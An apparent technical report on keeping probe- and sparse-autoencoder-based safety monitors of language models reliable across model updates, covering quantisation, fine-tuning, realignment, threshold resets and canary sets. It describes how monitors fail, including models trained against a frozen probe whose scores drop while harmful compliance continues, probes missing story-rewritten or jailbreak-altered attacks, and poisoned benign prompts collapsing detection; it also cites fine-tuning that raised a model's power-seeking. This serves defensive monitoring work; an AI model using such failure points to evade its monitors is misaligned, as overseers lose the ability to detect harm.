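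To tell whether a latent's cut-off is wrong or the latent now responds to something else, the owner can compare its values before the cut-off at zero in the old and new models, on identical tokens. If every value has risen by about the same amount, say 2, the latent still ranks tokens as before and only the cut-off is wrong. If the old and new values no longer correlate, the latent now responds to something else. A dense latent, one that fires on many tokens, may still be hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

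Some dense latents have no single fixed meaning even before an update, which makes them a poor choice for a monitor. In the middle layers, certain pairs seem to follow whichever topics the current text contrasts, such as casino facts against the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare against a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one side of a pair, the model's continuation usually moved towards that side's topic in the same text. But 53% to 80% of the continuations matched neither side when judged against examples from other texts.

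### Quantisation blurs latents

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded a model's weights to fewer bits and measured how closely each latent's activations correlated with those from the 16-bit model. A latent "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5. The main test ran 500,000 tokens through each version of Gemma-2-2B, using a layer-12 SAE with 16,384 latents.

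| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model got better at predicting text, but nearly a fifth of the latents degraded. At 6 bits, only about half of the latents survived, although perplexity rose by just 4% and fell by 3.5% with a longer context.

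The improvement in perplexity is the least reliable part of this result. The unrounded Gemma model had a perplexity of 459, while Pythia-70M, a model about thirty times smaller, had about 68 under a similar procedure. Something in the set-up, perhaps a missing start-of-text token, was probably hurting Gemma, so a change of a few per cent may not carry over to normal use. Pythia gives cleaner evidence. Its perplexity rose by only 2.3% at 7 bits, yet 13.7% of its latents degraded. In both models, at least 98% of latents survived at 8 bits, but only between just over half and three-fifths survived at 6 bits.

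The number of latents that survive also depends on the correlation cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% would survive with a cut-off of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95. Most of the affected latents are blurred, and a latent with a correlation of 0.85 may still separate harmful prompts from benign ones about as well as before. This partly explains why quantisation looks much worse here than in Duan's probe benchmark, where even 4-bit quantisation seldom lowered a probe's AUC by much. The rounding methods also differ, since the latent study rounded each weight to the nearest allowed value, while several formats in the probe benchmark use methods designed to limit the error.

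Duan counted only latents that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, which left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384. A latent for requests about nerve agents would almost certainly fire less often, so the study didn't measure the kind of latent that a safety monitor is most likely to track. Some indirect evidence suggests that rare latents degrade less. Among the latents Duan counted, those that fired often were more likely to degrade. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found the same for pruning. It divided features into five groups by firing rate, and in 11 of 17 combinations of model, method and severity, the rarer the group, the better its features survived. These results should reassure a monitor's owner only if they also hold for much rarer latents.

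A latent's peak activation is a better predictor of whether it will survive. On Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the quarter of latents with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. Rounding adds an error of roughly similar size to every latent, so the error is larger relative to a weak latent's signal. A simple classifier that used four such statistics from the unrounded model predicted survival with an AUC of 0.97, so an owner can identify the vulnerable latents before anyone quantises the model. Pruning tends to damage the same latents. When Duan pruned Gemma to a similar perplexity, the rank correlation between latent damage under pruning and under quantisation was 0.98.

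### Fine-tuning makes old latents fire in new places

Fine-tuning can change the latents a lot even when the activations seem to barely change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four small datasets and compared each resulting model with the original on held-out examples of the same task. Chopra measured the cosine similarity between the two models' raw activations, and between their vectors of latent values.

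| Training data | Examples | Raw cosine, layer 22 | Latent cosine, layer 7 | Latent cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 50 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The gap between the two measures is unsurprising, given massive activations and the many latents that fire just above their cut-offs. The low latent cosines still mean that a latent-based monitor's inputs have changed. The cosines were lowest in the deepest of the three layers tested, where frozen SAEs also did worst in several of the earlier experiments. Some of the affected latents were unrelated to the task.

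Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, studied the larger change from a base model to its chat version. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths. They then measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as they changed first the text and then the model.

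| Model and text | Change in FVU |
|---|---|
| Base model, web text | Starting point |
| Base model, chat logs | About 5 percentage points higher |
| Chat model, chat logs | A further 2 to 3 points higher |

Most of the total rise of seven or eight points came from the change of text, which is another reason to keep the canary set fixed. On the Qwen2.5 models, the FVU hardly rose. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in Qwen's original training data. SAEs trained on the chat models did about nine points better than the old ones on chat logs, but they were also trained on chat text, so this gap doesn't measure staleness alone.

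An old SAE could reconstruct the chat model well simply because the activations had barely changed. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues ran identical web text through both models and kept only the tokens whose activations had a cosine below 0.9, which was 13% to 17% of them, depending on depth. On these tokens they computed two ratios. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error with the distance between the two models' activations:

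ER = MSE(x_chat, SAE(x_chat)) / MSE(x_chat, x_base),

where MSE is the mean squared error. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio divides the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either:

IR = |f_base ∩ f_chat| / |f_base ∪ f_chat|.

The IR ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, the two share about 18 of them at an IR of 0.1 and about 67 at an IR of 0.5.

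The explained ratio (ER) mostly reflects that the SAE's reconstruction is good. If two activations have equal norms and a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least 20% of the squared norm, so any SAE whose error is under 10% of the squared norm has an ER below 0.5. The intersection ratio is more informative for a monitor. Between a third and four-fifths of the latents active on these tokens had been replaced by others, although the SAE still reconstructed the activations. This figure covers only the minority of tokens whose activations had moved most, and it counts weak and strong latents equally.

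Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features fire in new situations and seldom creates new ones. They call this "feature drift". The drift can be larger in CLIP, where Morelli and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed about 80% of the feature overlap they measured, but reconstruction also collapsed in that case.

### The refusal case

Refusal of harmful requests is a behaviour that chat training adds, which makes it a good test of feature drift. Galichin and colleagues studied it in the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

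1. They subtracted the chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, at the last token before the reply. This gives the "refusal direction", which earlier work had shown to control refusal.
2. They encoded both models' activations with the base model's SAE and listed the 64 latents that rose most on harmful instructions, separately for each model.
3. They combined the directions of each list to approximate the refusal direction.
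4. They removed each approximation from the chat model's activations during harmful requests, and added it during harmless ones.

Only five latents were on both lists. The chat model's list approximated the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.51, and the base model's with 0.34. Removing the chat model's approximation cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the refusal direction itself, while removing the base model's cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat model's approximation made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests, while adding the base model's had almost no effect.

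An owner who had chosen latents on the base model to detect harmful requests would thus have been monitoring a largely different set from the one that responds to them in the chat model. Part of the difference may come from the input, since the chat model received its template and the base model received plain text. Running both models on the same plain text would separate this effect from the effect of the model change. Even the better list matched the refusal direction only loosely, leaving 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained.

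### When an old label stops being true

A latent keeps its old label even when it starts to fire on different passages. In the refusal case, some latents that responded to something else in the base model now respond to harmful instructions, so an analyst reading their old labels would misunderstand the alarm.

A latent's label can also become too broad if the latent stops firing on some of what it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. Gupte and colleagues tested pruned models for this problem, called "feature absorption". For example, a latent for words that begin with S might not fire on "snake" if a snake latent also carries that information. Explained variance wouldn't reveal the gap because the reconstruction is just as good, and a quick look at the S latent's strongest examples wouldn't either because it still fires on most S-words.

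An owner can retest a latent's label without writing a new one. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* sorts documents into bins by how strongly a latent fires on them, then gives a language model only the label and 50 of the documents and asks it to guess each document's bin. The label's score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bins. The study tested classifiers that kept only latents scoring at least 0.7. After an update, the owner would keep the old label and compute the true bins from the updated model's activations. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 would show that the label no longer predicts when the latent fires. With 50 documents, a score near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a fall of 0.1 could be chance.

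### A new SAE is a poor yardstick

Training a new SAE on the updated model and counting how many of the old latents reappear doesn't work, because even two SAEs trained on the same model differ, as Delisle and Tan found with GPT-2. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched latents between the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a match as a shared feature if both methods produced it and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

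By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other SAE had no similar latent.

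If only 30% of the old latents reappear after an update, that figure alone doesn't show how much the update changed. The owner also needs a baseline from a second SAE trained on the old model with a different seed. If the old model's two SAEs share 32% of their latents and the old and new models' SAEs share 30%, the update accounts for very little of the mismatch.

Starting both SAEs from the same weights can cause the opposite error, making them look alike for reasons unrelated to the models. Google used one seed for all the SAEs in its first Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains why other researchers could match latents so well between neighbouring layers.

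Researchers are trying to make dictionaries more repeatable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the latent values often vary between runs even where the directions are fairly stable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tries to make both the values and the directions more consistent by replacing the encoder, which computes all the latent values in one pass, with a search for the best values for each input. Until such methods are standard, an owner should use a refit SAE to compare scores, not to match individual latents.

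### Good reconstruction doesn't identify the right latents

The seed results raise a further doubt about explained variance and similar scores, because very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an SAE scores if most of its dictionary is random. It compared a normal SAE with three restricted ones on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active per token.

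| SAE | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 |
| Decoder directions must stay within a cosine of 0.8 of random starting values | 0.79 |
| Encoder directions random and fixed | 0.60 |
| Decoder directions random and fixed | 0.58 |

The second row is the most striking but also the easiest to overrate, because a cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37°, which leaves plenty of room to learn. The last two rows are cleaner controls. In them, a dictionary can explain more than half of the variance with directions that nobody fitted to the model. The restricted SAEs also did nearly as well on standard tests of whether latents have clear descriptions.

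In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered just 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model, so the percentages may not carry over to real models. But the experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance without having a latent for a rare concept, even on the model it was trained for.

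An explained variance of 80% after an update is therefore no evidence that any particular latent still works. A latent that reliably fires on requests for nerve agents is still a useful monitor, whether or not it matches a "true" feature of the model. The monitor's owner can directly measure how reliably it fires by using labelled prompts.

### Concepts that the old dictionary lacks

An update can teach the model a concept for which the old SAE has no latent. The toy dictionary from the first section has directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and allows one active latent per token. Suppose the updated model represents a new concept by the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). At a strength of 5, the activation is (0, 3, 4). The encoder computes 0, 3, 4 and 2.4 for the four latents and keeps only the largest, so the new concept appears under the third latent's old label. The rest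 of the activation, (0, 3, 0), accounts for 36% of its squared length and ends up in the reconstruction error, which most monitors ignore.

A crosscoder is an SAE that looks for such concepts by learning one dictionary for two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works. The encoder reads both models' activations for the same token and computes one value f_j for each latent j. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model, and the crosscoder rebuilds the two activations separately:

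ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j,base + b_base, ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + b_chat.

If a latent matters only to the chat model, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. The relative size of the two directions is

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖)).

A latent with lengths of 2 for the chat model and 0.1 for the base model has Δ = 0.975. Minder and colleagues call latents with Δ above 0.9 "chat-only", those below 0.1 "base-only", and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared.

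The original crosscoder produced many false chat-only latents because of its training penalty, f_j(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖). If a concept is weak in the base model, including its base direction adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so training sets that direction to zero even though the concept is there. The penalty is also 2f_j both for one shared latent with two directions of length 1 and for two separate latents with one such direction each, so a shared concept can show up as a chat-only latent and a base-only one.

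Minder and colleagues detected these errors by measuring how much of each supposedly chat-only latent was present in the base model's activations. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the original design failed this test. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch, with no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem. Several of its chat-only latents represented different grounds for refusal, and one represented false statements by the user. Another fired strongly on "When were you scared?" and much more weakly on "When are people scared?". About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the chat template's tokens, so an owner who excludes those tokens would miss most of their activity.

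These latents do affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the half of them with the highest Δ to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. On the first few tokens of a reply, this reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions by 50%, while the other half reduced it by 6%. But the crosscoder misses a lot, because over whole replies, the part of the chat activations that it failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than all of its latents together.

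A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that fires in new places. Galichin and colleagues' drifting features and Minder and colleagues' chat-only latents may therefore be partly the same thing. The old label is wrong in both cases, but the old dictionary can represent the old concept and not the new one.

Small updates are harder for crosscoders than the change from a base model to a chat model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several designs on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow behaviour. The kind of crosscoder that Minder and colleagues recommend found a latent for the behaviour in four or five of the ten, depending on its settings, and another earlier design found one in six. The paper's own design found one in all ten by setting aside part of the dictionary for differences between the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026)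 also reserves latents for each model, and compares models with different architectures. All these methods need activations from both models and new training for every update, which is the work that an owner hopes to avoid by keeping the old SAE.

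## Has the signal moved, or has it gone?

An owner who finds that a monitor is stale can try to repair it, starting with the method that takes the least work. Which repair works helps to explain what the update did. If a small adjustment is enough, the updated model still carries the signal in a shifted or rearranged form. If even a newly trained monitor fails, the signal may no longer be readable at that point in the model.

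### What each repair reveals

For a probe, the repairs run from a new threshold to a full refit.

| Cheapest repair that works | What the owner needs | What the update probably did |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Stored benign prompts | Shifted or stretched the scores but kept their order |
| Realignment | Unlabelled prompts and both models | Moved the information to other directions |
| Refit | Labelled prompts | Left the property readable, but not in the way the old probe read it |
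| None of these | | May have removed the information, or put it where a linear probe at that layer and token can't read it |

Realignment translates the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates. The owner runs the same prompts through both models and fits a map that predicts each old activation from the new one, x_old ≈ A x_new + c. The frozen probe then scores the mapped activation. The probe in the first section had weights (2, −1, 0.5) and an offset of −1, and it gave a prompt with activation (1.5, 0.5, 1) a score of 2. If an update swaps the first two coordinates, the same prompt produces (0.5, 1.5, 1) and scores −1. A map that swaps them back restores the score of 2.

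The score of a realigned probe is

w·(A x_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x_new + (w·c + b),

so a realigned probe is simply a new linear probe with weights Aᵀw. If the owner fits the map by least squares, these are the weights that best predict the old probe's scores from the new activations. Realignment is then equivalent to training a new probe with the old probe's scores in place of labels. It copies the old probe's mistakes, and it fails if the new activations no longer predict the old scores. A refit can still succeed in that case, because the new model may represent the property in a way that the old probe never used.

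### How much of the loss a repair recovers

The recovery fraction compares the AUC that a repair regains with the AUC that the update cost:

recovery fraction = (AUC_repaired − AUC_frozen) / (AUC_old − AUC_frozen).

The recovery fraction is 1 if the repair restores the old AUC and 0 if it leaves the AUC unchanged. It is negative if the repair makes the probe worse, and above 1 if the repaired probe beats the old one. For example, Duan's privacy probes had an AUC of 0.855 on the old models and lost about 0.14 after fine-tuning, which left 0.715. A realigned probe with an AUC of 0.853 has a recovery fraction of 0.138/0.140, or 0.99.

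The recovery fraction is unreliable when the update did little damage. If a probe's AUC falls from 0.993 to 0.988 and a repair lowers it to 0.983, the recovery fraction is −1, even though the repair changed the AUC by only 0.005. A fraction of 1 means only that the probe has regained its old AUC. A refit probe may do better, as it did on all eight of Tsatsos's successor models.

### Evidence that the signal usually moves

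Duan first refitted probes on the updated models. The median recovery fraction across 42 cells was 0.981, so the property was typically almost as easy to read as before. This isn't very surprising for the privacy and harmfulness probes, because a language model that lost all trace of such facts about a text would be a poor model. A successful refit would be more informative for a monitor of the model's own beliefs or intentions.

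Realignment is a stricter test because it has to recover the old probe's scores without labels. Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts outside the test set, and applied it to all four kinds of probe. Of the 216 cells, 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, which included 51 of the 54 privacy cells but only 9 of the 54 refusal cells.

The AUCs are better evidence than the count of 111, because a repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. A typical frozen privacy probe, at about 0.715, already met the second condition. Realigned privacy probes reached AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the old models, and realigned harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. These are the best label-free results for each update, so they may be slightly too high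 if Duan tried several maps.

Two controls tested whether any map would have worked as well. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. The other fitted the map on shuffled pairs, matching each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt. Both gave large negative recovery fractions, as expected if they destroyed the signal, since a privacy probe that falls from 0.715 to chance has a recovery fraction of about −1.5. The real map therefore worked because it was fitted on pairs that matched each prompt's new activation with its own old one.

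Duan's list of repairs also included score calibration, a probe trained on a few labels, and full retraining. The experiment doesn't show how the repairs compare, because realignment came first on the list and always passed. Calibration was very unlikely to pass anyway, since shifting or stretching the scores doesn't change the AUC.

Realignment doesn't always work this well. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which label-free alignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refit one, but in some cases levelled off below the refit probe or did worse than the frozen one.

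### Why realignment can leave the alarms wrong

Shire and Kim judged realignment by the false-positive rate at the old threshold. They fitted ridge maps and Procrustes maps. A ridge map is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients, and it can stretch, shrink and mix coordinates. A Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect the activations around their average, so it preserves distances.

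The table counts the updates for which the realigned probe's false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5. The maps in these columns were fitted on the stored benign prompts used to set the threshold.

| Updates | Off target, ridge map | Off target, Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: mostly base to chat | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Phase 2: mostly between chat models | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
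| Shire and Kim's own adapters | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

None of the realigned probes was stale by Duan's AUC criteria, but their alarms were often wrong. In Phase 2, the ridge map seems to have done harm. Only three of those nine updates had moved the frozen probe's rate by more than a factor of 1.5, so the map must have pushed about six probes away from a target rate they had been close to.

One plausible reason is that a ridge map shrinks the scores. The map was fitted on about 1,000 prompts to predict thousands of coordinates, and a penalised fit with so little data pulls its predictions towards the average. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of them. If the map reduces the standard deviation to 0.85, the same threshold flags only 0.3%. The AUC stays the same if the harmful scores shrink towards the same average by the same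 factor. Shire and Kim considered this explanation, but their predictions about the two maps had mixed results, so it remains uncertain.

The choice of prompts may matter too. In a separate test, Shire and Kim fitted the ridge map on both harmful and benign prompts. They predicted that this map would set the alarms worse than no repair in at least four of seven updates, but it did so in none.

The two studies reach different conclusions about realignment mainly because they used it to fix different problems. Duan's frozen probes had lost much of their ranking accuracy, and realignment restored it. Shire and Kim's frozen probes still ranked prompts almost perfectly by their old standard, so realignment could only improve or worsen the alarms. Duan didn't report the false-positive rate at the old threshold after realignment, so neither study shows whether realignment that restores a badly damaged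 ranking also corrects the alarms. An owner who realigns a probe therefore has to check its threshold afterwards.

### Re-setting the threshold

The repair that takes the least work, resetting the threshold, was enough to correct the false-positive rate for Shire and Kim's updates. They ran the 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that at most 1% of the scores reached. Averaged over many splits of the data, the false-positive rate in the nine Phase 1 comparisons was 0.98 to 1.02 times its target. With fresh benign prompts from the same source, it was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target.

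A single reset is less precise than these averages. With 1,000 prompts, the resulting false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so an owner aiming for 1% will typically get between 0.7% and 1.3%. The prompts also have to resemble the benign traffic on which the owner validated the threshold. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study in which using benign prompts from a different population left the rate off target.

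A new threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the old detection rate. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts in the Aegis dataset, down from 40%, and 63% in WildGuardMix, down from 71%. Its AUC had barely changed, but it had become worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts among those it scored highest, which no threshold can fix. After the other Phase 1 updates, detection was close to its old level or higher.

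Varshney's simulation shows the same limit more sharply. Re-setting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a constant shift in the scores, but less than half of that lost to a weaker signal. An owner can therefore diagnose the problem by re-setting the threshold and checking the detection rate. If the rate returns to its old level, the scores had mostly shifted, but if it stays low, the ranking also needs repair.

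Live traffic is a poor substitute for stored prompts. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful, and the old threshold flags 1% of benign prompts and 40% of harmful ones, or 1.39% of all prompts. A monitor's owner without stored prompts could choose a new threshold that also flags 1.39% of traffic. Shire and Kim found that this works while the share of harmful prompts stays the same, giving 0.98 to 1.09 times the target rate. But when that share rose from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts made up most of the flagged prompts and pushed the threshold up. On Aegis, the monitor then caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

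### When a refit fails

A poor refit probe doesn't prove that the information has gone. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained the small model Gemma-3-1B to write less toxic replies, using a text classifier to choose which replies to reward. Probes that they fitted afterwards had an AUC of only 0.770, but older probes, fitted before the training and not used in it, still had an AUC of 0.866 on the same model. The refit probes alone would therefore have made the loss of signal look larger than it was.

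The information was therefore easier to read than the refit suggested. Toxic replies had fallen from 23% to 11% of the total, which may have left too few positive examples to train a good new probe. Chance may also have affected the result, since Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe their results as noisy.

Before concluding that a signal has gone, the monitor's owner can fit a new probe on the old model with the same number of labels. If that probe also performs poorly, the problem is the training data. If it performs well, the owner can try other layers, other tokens and a small neural network on the updated model. If these all fail, the owner has shown only that those kinds of classifier didn't find the signal in those places.

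### Adapting a sparse autoencoder

The owner of an SAE can keep training it on the updated model's activations instead of starting again. The researchers who tested base-model SAEs on chat models in 2024 tried this with Mistral-7B. They adapted the base model's SAE using 5 million tokens, about 0.6% of the 800 million they had used to train an SAE for the chat model from scratch.

| SAE, tested on the chat model | L0 | Explained variance | Loss added by splicing, in nats |
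|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE, unchanged | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
| Old SAE, fine-tuned | 86 | 65.4% | 0.11 |
| New SAE from scratch | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 |

Fine-tuning closed 89% of the gap in explained variance and about half of the small gap in splicing loss. Most of the explained-variance gap came from a few outlier tokens that the old SAE reconstructs badly, so the fine-tuned SAE may have improved mainly on those. This was the researchers' first attempt and they had not tuned the settings, so a better result with similar compute seems possible.

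Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the old latents still work. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, fine-tuning the original SAE closed most of the reconstruction gap between the models trained on their own text and the controls. Gupte and colleagues also trained classifiers on the SAE's latent values, using either all the latents or only the best one, two or five for a task.

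On Pythia-160M, classifiers that used all the latents did about as well as on the control, whether or not the SAE was fine-tuned. Classifiers restricted to a few latents got worse with each generation, especially those that used only one, and fine-tuning the SAE did not repair them. The information was still there, but it had spread over more latents. A monitor that tracks one latent can therefore fail in a way that explained variance cannot detect.

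A linear autoencoder shows how this can happen. Suppose its decoder W has perpendicular directions of length 1, and fine-tuning replaces W with WQ, where Q is a rotation. The reconstruction depends only on the space that the directions span, and

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ,

so it doesn't change. But the latent values change from z to Qᵀz.

In an example with two latents, the first separates harmful prompts from benign ones and the second tracks something unrelated. A harmful prompt has the values (4, 0) and a benign one has (0, 4). Rotating them by 45° gives (2.83, −2.83) and (2.83, 2.83). The first latent is now the same for both prompts, so a monitor that uses only that latent can no longer distinguish them. A probe on both latents can, because 0.707 times the first minus 0.707 times the second gives the original 4 and 0. This probe needs new weights, so an owner who adapts an SAE also has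 to refit any probe that uses its latents.

The argument proves only that good reconstruction can coexist with scattered information. A real SAE has to describe each activation with only a few active latents, which rules out many rotations. On Gemma-2-2B, Gupte and colleagues found no lasting loss of this kind. Classifiers that use few latents were most clearly damaged at the middle layer, and fine-tuning repaired much of that damage. Switching off selected latents gave mixed results on both models. One training run per sequence of models is too few to show which pattern is more common.

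### When training used the monitor's own score

Some developers train a model by rewarding it when a probe's score for an unwanted property goes down. The probe is then no longer an independent check on the result. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when harmfulness probes stayed fixed during such training, their scores fell as intended, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. Newly fitted probes could still detect harmfulness in the activations.

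In such a case the signal is still there, but the frozen monitor no longer detects it. Its owner would see fewer alarms and could easily mistake the drop for better behaviour by the model.

In another test in the same paper, the researchers kept updating the probes during training. Harmful compliance fell substantially, and newly fitted probes could still detect the property afterwards. Those for harmfulness had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. Those for dishonesty, tested on a third model, had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally.

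A frozen probe doesn't always stop working after this kind of training. Wehner and Fritz also used toxicity probes to choose which replies to reward, and the original probes still had AUCs of 0.977 to 0.987 afterwards. When they instead added the probe's score as a penalty during fine-tuning, the original probes reached 0.942 to 0.958 and newly fitted ones 0.957 to 0.973. These differences are small and come from single runs on one small model.

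The monitor's owner should therefore check whether any stage of the update used the monitor's score. If so, a fall in alarms is not evidence of safer behaviour unless a newly fitted probe and direct tests of the model's replies also indicate safer behaviour.

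## How should the check be run when the next update arrives?

Most of these checks compare the new model with the old one, so the owner has to prepare while the old model is still running. The owner chooses the canary prompts, stores the old model's results and measures how much those results vary when nothing has changed. After the update, the owner starts with the checks that take the least effort and uses their results to decide whether to reuse, repair or retrain the monitor.

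### Choosing the canary prompts

A canary set should cover every kind of input the monitor will meet, because error rates differ widely between them. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested probes for cyberattack requests on different kinds of input. The table gives the error rates of the probe selected for further experiments, all measured on the same model.

| Kind of prompt | Errors |
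|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% flagged |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% flagged |
| Harmless conversations about security, several turns long | 11.5% flagged |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | 1.2% flagged |
| Short attack requests | 8.6% missed |
| Conversations that turn malicious over several turns | 26% missed |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | 3.0% missed |
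| Attack requests altered with known jailbreaks | 2.4% missed |
| Attack requests that a language model rewrote as stories | 42% missed |

A canary set of ordinary prompts and short attacks would not have revealed the probe's two worst weaknesses.

The check should include a separate group of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Google got its prompts of this kind from security experts, and one asked for an explanation of how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. In their 2025 study of low-compute classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used OR-Bench prompts for the same purpose and expected more false alarms on them than on typical traffic. The owner should therefore report this group's results separately and set the threshold on ordinary prompts.

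Long prompts matter most when an update extends the model's context window. Llama 3.1, for example, raised Llama 3's limit from 8,192 tokens to 131,072. In Google's tests, a simple linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts. The old model can't process the longest new prompts, so the owner has to judge the new model's results on them without old results for comparison.

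Each harm category the monitor covers needs its own labelled positives. Shire and Kim kept between 47 and 99 harmful prompts for each of three categories.

The owner should run all these prompts with the chat format and system prompt used in deployment. If the update changes the format, running the new model with both the old and new formats separates the effect of the format change from the effect of the new weights.

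A monitor that reads replies needs two tests. In the first, the owner runs the old model's stored replies through both models, so that only the model changes. In the second, the new model writes its own replies, since the monitor will read those in use. The second test needs fresh labels, because a prompt that used to produce a harmful reply may now produce a refusal.

For models that reason before they answer, the reasoning setting is part of the format too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model would take resources or powers that its task did not need. With reasoning on, the model gave the right answer about as often as a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often.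 An owner who tests replies in only one setting can therefore miss a large change in the other.

Canary prompts also have to stay out of the update's training data. Shire and Kim removed every training conversation whose prompt matched one of their evaluation prompts, but one dataset still contained 763 evaluation prompts in other turns. The owner should therefore search whole conversations for matches.

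Access to the set also needs limits. When Shire and Kim corrupted 1% of the stored benign prompts and reset the threshold on that set, the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The few highest-scoring prompts determine the threshold, so someone can read them before any reset to confirm that they are benign.

### What to store with the monitor

The owner should save the following while the old model is still available:

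- **The model:** a hash of the weights, the configuration, the tokeniser and the chat template.
- **Where the monitor reads:** the layer, the token positions and the rule that combines tokens into one score.
- **The monitor:** its weights, and the means and spreads or the scaling factor that it applies to activations.
- **The threshold:** its value, its target false-positive rate and the prompts that set it.
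- **The canary results:** the exact tokens of each prompt and the old model's score for it, or the values of the tracked latents.
- **The old activations:** these allow realignment later, when the old model may no longer be available.
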